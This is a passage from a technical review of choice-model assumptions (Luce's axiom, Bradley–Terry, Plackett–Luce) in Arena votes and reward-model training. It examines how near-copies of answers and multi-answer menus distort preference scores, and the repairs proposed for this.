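| 2023–24, code prompts only | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| 2023–24, first four weeks of each model dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 2025, ties dropped | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.16 |

Arena's leaderboard counts a tie as half a win for each side. This pulls the odds towards even, most strongly for the pairs that tie most often, and so hides part of the effect. For scores computed this way, the multipliers are nearer 1.1 than 1.3.

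The multipliers barely changed when each language model got a separate score for every week, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. Both checks test whether timing produced a false effect, which could happen because Arena shows a new model heavily after its launch and often against its predecessor.

The 2025 votes cover 53 newer language models. They provide a weaker replication, with about a thirteenth as many votes. All three multipliers are above 1, but each individual interval reaches 1 or comes very close to it. A joint test, which also included pairs with 30 to 49 decisive votes, rejected Bradley–Terry (p = 0.008 after allowing for extra variation in the votes).

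Models from the same family also write alike, and the similarity of their answers predicts decisiveness. In the 2025 votes, each standard deviation of similarity in wording was associated with a 12 per cent higher multiplier, and family labels added almost no information once the statistical model included wording. In a 2024 sample that included the text of the answers, similarity of formatting, especially bulleted and numbered lists, predicted decisiveness better than wording did, and family labels still added information. In both years, similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor than surface similarity. These are correlations, and pairs of models that write alike may also share strengths that the text measures miss.

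The practical gains from a correction are small. On votes held back from the fitting, plain Bradley–Terry put the log-odds between relatives about 9 per cent too close to even, and the multipliers cut this to about 4 per cent. A fuller correction, which also let relatives tie more often, reduced the average prediction error over all votes by about 0.1 per cent, nearly all of it by predicting ties better. When Bakshi and colleagues applied the correction unchanged to the 2025 votes, any improvement in predicting winners was too small to distinguish from zero.

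The leaderboard hardly moved either, because about 89 per cent of votes are between unrelated models. The largest change in the 2023–24 data was 8 points on Arena's scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and no two versions or sizes of the same model swapped places. The error matters more to a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. In simulations, about 260 votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the new one's win rate to within 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes against other models were off by about 2.5 percentage points, and adding more votes did not remove that error.

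### Menus of three, with machines as judges

Bakshi and colleagues tested the axiom itself by replacing the voters with language models, so that they could control which answers each voter chose from. Eight models answered 200 Arena prompts. Four others (DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5) picked the best of two or three anonymous answers, making 138,400 judgments in total.

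A typical menu held an answer from Llama 3.1 70B, an answer from an unrelated model (the outsider) and a third answer. The third answer came from either Llama 3.3 70B, a near-copy of Llama 3.1, or another unrelated model of about the same strength. Under the choice axiom, the odds of choosing the outsider over Llama 3.1 should be the same in both menus. If the near-copy takes votes mostly from Llama 3.1, those odds should be higher when the near-copy is present.

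Pooled over prompts, the log-odds rose by 0.10 on average (0.05 to 0.16), which raises the odds by about 10 per cent. The estimate was positive for all four judges. Under the nested logit formula, a shift of 0.10 among three options of equal score corresponds to a λ of about 0.86 and a k of about 1.17, which is within the range of the Arena multipliers. But a single nested logit does not describe both kinds of menu. For three of the four judges, the λ values estimated from pairs predicted choices from three answers worse than Luce's rule did.

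Pooling can also create such a shift when every choice obeys Luce's rule, as it did for the two groups of car buyers in the previous section. Here the groups would be prompts. If two siblings do well and badly on the same prompts, they compete mainly with each other. When Bakshi and colleagues compared the odds within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. The shift was 0.12 for both GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, with intervals above zero, but slightly negative and compatible with zero for Gemini and Claude. The experiment therefore supports a red-bus pattern in pooled choices but gives only mixed evidence of one in repeated choices from the same answers.

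*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) had earlier tested whether a third answer could reverse the ranking of the other two. Llama 3 judges saw answers A and B with either C or D. Swapping C for D reversed the ranking of A and B in 7 to 11 per cent of cases when the third answer was placed last, and in 14 to 17 per cent when it was placed first. This difference suggests that layout as well as content affects these judges.

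Jev, a commercial system that assigns probabilities to a list of labels, such as the possible purposes of a bank customer's message, treats a near-copy of a label as a partial substitute for it. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) added a paraphrase of the strongest wrong label. The right label's probability fell from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas Luce's rule predicts a fall to about 0.49. Elimination by aspects predicts nearly the observed result, but it also predicts that the wrong label and its paraphrase would split the remaining probability evenly, and the paraphrase got only about a third. Jev therefore departs from both theories, but it classifies text rather than judging the quality of answers, so the result doesn't show how people vote.

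### Human choices outside Arena

The PRISM data set comes closest to a menu test with people. Its participants wrote a prompt, saw up to four short answers from different language models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). Bakshi and colleagues analysed 7,990 of these opening screens, from 1,396 people. After allowing for each model's average rating, they found a correlation of 0.50 between ratings of two versions of the same model on one screen, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models, a pattern consistent with correlated noise.

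The evidence from choices is less clear. Treating the top-rated answer as the choice, Bakshi and colleagues estimated that having a second version of a model on the menu raised the log-odds of choosing a model from outside the pair over the first version by 0.17 (interval −0.06 to 0.39). The correlations in the ratings predict a shift of about 0.20, so the estimate fits correlated noise, but it does not rule out Luce's rule, which predicts no shift. Only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, showed a clear shift (0.40, interval 0.08 to 0.69). The newer PRISM-X experiment cannot test for this effect because its 530 participants always compared the same four systems.

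MultiPref, a set of human comparisons among six language models, pairs every model with every other equally often, which avoids the concern that Arena chooses which pairs to show. The multiplier was 1.47 for the one pair that were two sizes of the same model and 1.11 for models from the same lab, but both intervals include 1.

Developers who train reward models often ask people to compare two answers from the same language model, but Arena has no such pairs. Bakshi and colleagues looked for them in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Pairs of summaries from the same system gave a k of 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24), but the estimate was only 1.02 in the part of the data meant for training reward models. Among pairs of machine-written summaries, k also fell as the summaries became more similar, the opposite of the Arena pattern. Bakshi and colleagues call the test inconclusive,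 which is justified given the conflicting estimates.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people show attraction or compromise effects when they choose among language-model answers, so regularity is untested for these judgments. Models' own choices give conflicting hints. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reported the attraction effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when they chose among job candidates, but in Jev a label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer. Laboratory work on people offers little guidance, because the attraction effect was reliable mainly when numbers described the options, and chatbot answers are rarely described that way.

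### What could make relatives decisive

The Arena votes are better evidence for the pattern than for its cause. One possible cause is correlated noise within a single vote. Another is that people compare similar options on their few differences, as psychologists had found in choices between gambles and between celebrities.

Differences between voters could produce the same multipliers even if every voter followed Bradley–Terry. Suppose half of all voters like long answers and half like short ones. When a long-winded model is compared with a terse one, the log-odds are +2 for voters who like long answers and −1 for the rest, an average of 0.5. The pooled vote is 57 per cent, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.3. If two long-winded sibling models have log-odds of 0.5 for every voter, the better one wins 62 per cent of the time. The average log-odds are the same in both cases, but the pooled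 log-odds are about 1.7 times as large for the siblings because the disagreement over length doesn't affect the choice between them.

Prompts can differ in the same way. Bakshi and colleagues grouped the prompts into 20 topics and found that related models tended to do well on the same ones. But when they gave each language model a separate score for each topic, the multipliers in the 2025 votes rose slightly instead of disappearing. The topics are coarse, so two coding questions can still suit quite different models. Arena voters almost never judge the same pair of answers twice, so Arena's data cannot separate an effect within a single vote from differences between voters or between prompts within a topic.

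Xing attributes the failure of the product rule to limited attention. In this model the log-odds equal β times the real difference in quality, plus a term for habits such as favouring the answer on the left. β measures how much of the difference the voter notices. A constant β would only rescale the scores, but β can vary between pairs. Suppose the log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C, because the flaws in C are obvious next to B and hard to see next to A. A wins both its comparisons, yet a Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of votes on each pair ranks B first.

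In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers secretly swapped annotators' choices between two AI answers, and the annotators failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and found that their sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold.

If near-copies are hard to tell apart, limited attention should make votes between them less decisive, with k below 1. The Arena estimates are above 1, both when ties are dropped and when each tie counts as half a win for both sides. Counting ties matters because inattentive voters could call a tie, and dropping their votes would leave the decision to those who noticed a difference.

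The theory could fit the Arena result if shared wording and layout made the remaining differences easier to spot, so that β was higher for near-copies. The 2025 votes are weak evidence for this, since they were less decisive when the answers differed greatly in length. Attention would then work much like the ease of comparison that earlier experiments found for similar gambles, and the Arena votes alone could not distinguish attention's effect from correlated noise.

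## What the axiom's failure does to reward models, and the proposed repairs

In the Arena votes, the departures from Bradley–Terry were too small to change the leaderboard much. They can matter far more when people choose from menus of three or more answers. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, show that the same people with the same opinions can produce opposite scores, depending on how many answers they see at once. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a language model on a reward model's scores.)

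The example has three answers to one question, y1, y2 and y3. Sixty per cent of people like y1 and y2 equally and do not want y3, while the other 40 per cent want only y3. Anyone indifferent between two answers picks one at random.

### One population, several scores

When people see pairs, 60 per cent choose y1 over y3, so y3's score is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 of y1's. The same share choose y2 over y3, and y1 and y2 tie. These choices satisfy the product rule, and the Bradley–Terry model fits them perfectly.

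When people choose the best of all three, the majority splits between y1 and y2, so the shares are 30 per cent for y1, 30 for y2 and 40 for y3. Luce's rule then gives y3 a score 0.4/0.3 = 4/3 times y1's score. A reward model trained on these choices ranks y3 first, although most people prefer both y1 and y2 to it.

Xu and colleagues do not work out what happens with full rankings, but their assumptions settle it. With ties broken at random, 30 per cent of people rank y1, y2, y3 and 30 per cent rank y2, y1, y3. The remaining 40 per cent put y3 first and split evenly over the other two. Let y1 and y2 have a score of 1 and y3 a score of w. Under Plackett–Luce, each ranking with y3 last has probability 1/(2 + w) × 1/(1 + w), and each ranking with y3 first has probability w/(2 + w) × 1/2. Apart from a constant, the average log-likelihood is

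0.4 ln w − ln(2 + w) − 0.6 ln(1 + w).

Setting its derivative to zero gives 1.2w² + w − 0.8 = 0, so w = 1/2. The order is right, but the gap is wider than with pairs. After choosing y1 or y2 first, everyone in the majority picks the other over y3, which is further evidence against y3 under the model. The minority's second choice is between y1 and y2, so it provides no evidence about y3.

The table adds two cases in which the researcher splits each choice or ranking into pairs before fitting. Its last column gives the share of people who must like y1 and y2 for those answers to score higher than y3.

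| Data and model | Score of y3 relative to y1 | Support y1 and y2 need |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, Bradley–Terry | 2/3 | over 50% |
| Best of three, Luce's rule | 4/3 | over 67% |
| Best of three, split into winner against each loser | 4/3 | over 67% |
| Full rankings, Plackett–Luce | 1/2 | over 44% |
| Full rankings, split into all pairs | 2/3 | over 50% |

A near-copy hurts an answer when people choose the best of three, but helps it when they rank all the answers. In full rankings, even an answer favoured by only 45 per cent of people can win. Xu and colleagues suggest splitting a choice from a longer menu into pairs as a possible remedy. This works for full rankings but not for best-of-three choices, because people who choose y2 also prefer its near-copy, y1, to y3, and their choice does not show that.

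Both kinds of list are in current use. *Follow the Winners* (2026) names two methods, PRO and LiPO, that apply the Plackett–Luce likelihood directly to a language model's answers. *STAIF* (2026) uses only the top answer in each list, so its formula is the best-of-three formula extended to more options.

### When a majority loses

Xu and colleagues generalise the example to menus of K answers drawn at random from a base model, the language model before this training. A share ζ of its answers are of type 1, which a share p of people prefer, and the rest are of type 2. For K of three or more, type 2 gets the higher score if p < F(ζ), where

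F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^K) / (1 − ζ^K − (1 − ζ)^K).

F is the average share of type-1 answers in menus that contain both types. If all answers had equal scores, Luce's rule would predict that people choose type 1 from these menus with frequency F. If they choose it less often, the fit gives type 1 a lower score than the other type, even when most people prefer type 1.

With ζ = 0.8 and four answers, the threshold F is 0.3904/0.5888, or about 0.66, so a 60 per cent majority loses. The threshold is exactly 60 per cent with three answers and approaches 80 per cent as menus grow. With pairs, it is 50 per cent for any ζ. The majority can lose because the base model already writes mostly answers that the majority likes.

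The same condition applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the base model.

Xu and colleagues prove that under either method, the probability of a type-1 answer falls to zero as the data grow. This happens because, in their set-up, more data weakens the penalty for departing from the base model relative to the reward. With a fixed penalty, the trained model's probability of an answer is proportional to its base probability times exp(βu), where u is the logarithm of the answer's score and β sets the strength of training. If type 2 has 4/3 the score of type 1, the share of type-1 answers falls from 80 per cent in the base model to 75 per cent when β is 1, and to 18 per cent when β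 is 10.

### Why inclusive learning fails on pairs

Inclusive learning is meant to make a model produce each kind of answer as often as people want it. It scores each answer by the model's probability of producing it. In the example, pairwise choices make each type-1 answer 1.5 times as probable as each type-2 answer. With ten possible answers of each type, the model writes type 1 60 per cent of the time, as intended. If type 2 instead has 100 possible wordings, the share of type-1 answers falls to 15/(15 + 100), or 13 per cent.

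The scores fit the pairs correctly. The error arises when the model generates an answer, which amounts to choosing by Luce's rule among all possible answers, with each paraphrase counted as a separate option. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, which have more paraphrases, but they did not test that prediction. With pairs, reward training and DPO avoid the problem because they rescale the base model's probabilities, so a hundred paraphrases of an idea share the probability the base model gave that idea.

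### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues also trained reward models on answers to one question, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers, and GPT-4 tended to give more informative ones. To simulate annotators, they told GPT-4 to look for a concise answer 30 per cent of the time and an informative one 70 per cent of the time. One training set used pairs with one answer from each model, and the other used menus of four with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

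The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time in both formats. On new pairs, the reward model trained on pairs agreed with about 70 per cent of their choices, and the one trained on menus of four agreed with fewer than half. Each of the three GPT-4 answers in a menu got about 23 per cent of the choices, compared with 30 per cent for the single GPT-3.5 answer. Luce's rule therefore ranks the GPT-3.5 answer higher. It would have given the right order if GPT-4's answers had won 76 per cent of the time, or if each model had supplied two of the four answers.

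The experiment shows that a neural network trained on realistic text can make the predicted mistake. It doesn't show how often real data sets cause that mistake, because it used simulated annotators and a deliberately unbalanced menu, and results are reported for only one prompt (Xu and colleagues say others gave similar results).

### Near-copies in pairwise data

Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem in the example because the product rule holds. When the rule fails, pairwise scores also depend on which answers happen to be in the data. If every answer has its own free score, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate against the sampled rivals, which voting theorists call the Borda score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove this in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* by showing that, at the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals the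 observed one, and that the predicted rate rises with the score.

Suppose B beats A 60 per cent of the time and C 55 per cent of the time, while A beats C 80 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, A's average win rate is 60 per cent and B's is 57.5, so Bradley–Terry ranks A first although B beats both rivals. Adding an indistinguishable copy of B, again with equal votes on each pair, lowers A's average to 53.3 per cent and B's to 55, so B now ranks above A even though no one's preferences have changed.

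Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose giving less weight to answers that have close neighbours. They treat possible answers as points in a space and weight each sampled answer by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other sampled answer. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. In the example, B and its copy would each get half of B's original weight, and A would return to first place. The weights make the ranking stable, but the answer that beats all the others still does not come first.

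Procaccia and colleagues prove that small additions of this kind cannot change the weighted scores much if preferences vary smoothly with distance. In their test on answers to one prompt, with language models as annotators, adding near-copies changed the ordinary scores significantly more than the weighted ones. But the method still requires choosing how to measure the distance between answers. In the 2024 Arena sample, similar formatting predicted decisive votes better than similar meaning did, so a measure based on meaning alone could miss some of the resemblance that affects voters.

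### What menus of three can reveal

Another repair is to model the resemblance between options, which requires data that reveal it. Pairwise choices cannot identify even the noise distribution behind Luce's rule. A choice between two options depends only on the difference between their noise terms, and several distributions besides the Gumbel produce the same distribution of differences. Yellott's theorem that the noise must be Gumbel therefore requires choices among three options.

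That theorem assumes independent noise. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies the correlated probit model, in which the options' values follow a joint normal distribution, so the values of similar options can rise and fall together. If all the average values are equal, every pair splits 50 to 50 whatever the correlations, so pairwise choices carry no information about the correlations. More generally, the paper proves that for three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations give the same pairwise probabilities.

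Counting shows why. With three options, the model has four free numbers once the arbitrary zero point and scale are fixed, and the pairs supply only three probabilities. Best-of-three choices supply two more. Together they determine how often each full ranking of the three occurs, because

P(i over j over k) = P(j over k) − P(j is best of three).

These ranking probabilities identify the model, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues extend the proof to any number of options. The same extra information resolves the ambiguity in Xu and colleagues' example, where shares of 30, 30 and 40 per cent for y1, y2 and y3 could mean that y3 is the best answer or that y1 and y2 are substitutes. A 60 to 40 vote for y1 over y3 rules out the first reading.

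For n options, the number of observations needed grows roughly as n², and no method can do much better. That is demanding for reward models, where each option is one answer to one prompt. In practice, developers would have to predict correlations from the text.

The gains on real data were small. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used data on sushi, jokes and films. They gave each model a person's ranking of four items and used it to predict that person's choice between two others. The probit model trained on best-of-three choices beat the one trained on pairs by up to five percentage points. Compared with plain Luce scores, its median accuracy was the same in 14 of 16 comparisons, two points higher in one and one point lower in another. Modeling correlations made more difference when the task was to choose a set. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, selection by Luce scores gave two kinds of tuna,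 while the best-of-three probit replaced one with sea urchin, which appeals to different people than tuna does.

Correlated noise still cannot produce the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option raises another option's share. The model in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) can produce it. In the model's simplest form, a person has firm preferences between some options and none between others, and every ranking that respects the firm preferences is equally likely. Suppose someone prefers *a* to *c* and has no other firm preferences. Offered only *a* and *b*, they pick each half the time. With *c* added, three rankings respect the preference, and *a* comes first in two of them, so its share rises to two thirds. Plackett–Luce is a special case of the broader model. Li and colleagues report better fits than existing models on several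 data sets, but these results do not test whether the model improves reward models.

### Preferences without a score for each answer

Some methods replace scores with a general preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Unlike scores, these predictions can represent cycles. Nash learning from human feedback uses them to train a language model whose answers do as well as possible against the strongest opposing model, usually by comparing its answers with those from versions of itself.

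For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and no penalty for departing from the base model, the result is a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for giving each answer such that, on average, no other set wins a majority against it. If one answer beats every other, it gets all the probability. In the example of A, B and C, the lottery always picks B, whereas Bradley–Terry ranked A first.

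*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by asking a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for a favourite colour. Three of five simulated people ranked blue first, red second and green third, and the other two ranked red first, green second and blue third. Ordinary reward training made the model output red, which had the highest average win rate. When green was removed from the data, the model output blue. Training based on maximal lotteries produced blue in both cases, and each colour about a third of the time when the preferences formed a cycle. These results follow from the theory, so they mainly show that the training can reach its target in a very small case.

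Maura-Rivero and colleagues call this stability independence of irrelevant alternatives, but they mean Arrow's condition, adapted to lotteries. Maximal lotteries violate Luce's axiom. If red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one, the lottery gives red and blue equal odds, but if green is removed, it always picks red.

Adding exact copies of an answer does not change the total probability the lottery gives to that answer and its copies, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery however close they are to the original. If a reworded B beats the original by 50.1 to 49.9 and does equally well against the other answers, all of B's probability moves to the new wording. This shift is harmless when the wording hardly matters. Learning from pairs is a more basic limitation of these methods, because they do not model how a third answer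 on the screen changes a choice.

### When the right order is enough

The main defence of the simple models is that a reward model may not need accurate probabilities. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that it only has to rank answers correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best answer. They propose a simpler alternative to Bradley–Terry, in which an ordinary classifier predicts whether an answer won its comparison and the log-odds serve as the reward. They found it effective in experiments with six language models and more than 12,000 training runs.

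The argument works well when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It is weaker when the scores are used to train a language model under a fixed penalty, because the size of each gap then matters. If a base model gives two answers equal probability and their scores differ by log-odds of 0.41, training with β = 1 moves the split to 60 to 40. Doubling the gap preserves the order but moves the split to 69 to 31. The extra decisiveness between related models in the Arena votes is likewise an error in the size of a gap, not its direction.

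The defence also does not cover a wrong order, which best-of-three choices produced in the example of Xu and colleagues. Sun and colleagues' classifier would not necessarily help with near-copies either. It estimates how often an answer wins against a random rival, so with enough data it ranks answers by average win rate, as Bradley–Terry does. Sun and colleagues also assume that annotators judge a pair more accurately the further apart its true scores are. This assumption implies strong stochastic transitivity, which the experiments on gambles and celebrities contradicted.

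A related defence is that a reward model fits one network to a whole data set, so small local violations may average out. Sun and colleagues point out that a typical data set compares each answer only once, so the network must infer scores from features that many answers share. Averaging should remove scattered errors, but it will not remove a consistent one, such as a bias against any idea that the base model expresses often. Sharing parameters also creates new errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with a fixed set of features can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

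### Menus, near-copies and losses

Pairs are the safest format for a developer who wants one score per answer, and full rankings split into all their pairs are equivalent in the example. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) chose pairs in *VALUEFLOW* because they gave the best balance of reliability and cost when language models ranked texts by how strongly each expressed a value.

Larger menus have to be assembled more carefully, because drawing several answers at random from one model tends to fill the menu with versions of its most likely answer. Choosing one answer from each group of similar answers would prevent vote-splitting, but it requires the same judgment about similarity as the weights of Procaccia and colleagues. Removing near-copies discards the comparisons that a lab needs to tell whether a small revision is an improvement, so it may be better to show near-copies only in pairs.

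The choice of loss, the quantity that training minimises, can undo the benefit of well-chosen data. LiPO also has a version that weights each pair in a ranked list by its contribution to a measure of ranking quality. If that measure stresses the top of the list, training on full rankings becomes more like training only on comparisons between the winner and the losers. In the example of Xu and colleagues, y3 comes out ahead once a pair without the top answer counts for less than a third as much as a pair with it. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) protects Plackett–Luce training against errors in the rankings. That is a different problem, because everyone in the example of Xu and colleagues reports their preferences correctly.

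Developers who want to learn which answers are substitutes need a model that allows for correlation, and data from both pairs and menus of three, with some answers appearing in both. If they fit Luce's rule to the menus of three instead, they rank the answers in the wrong order despite having paid for the extra information.
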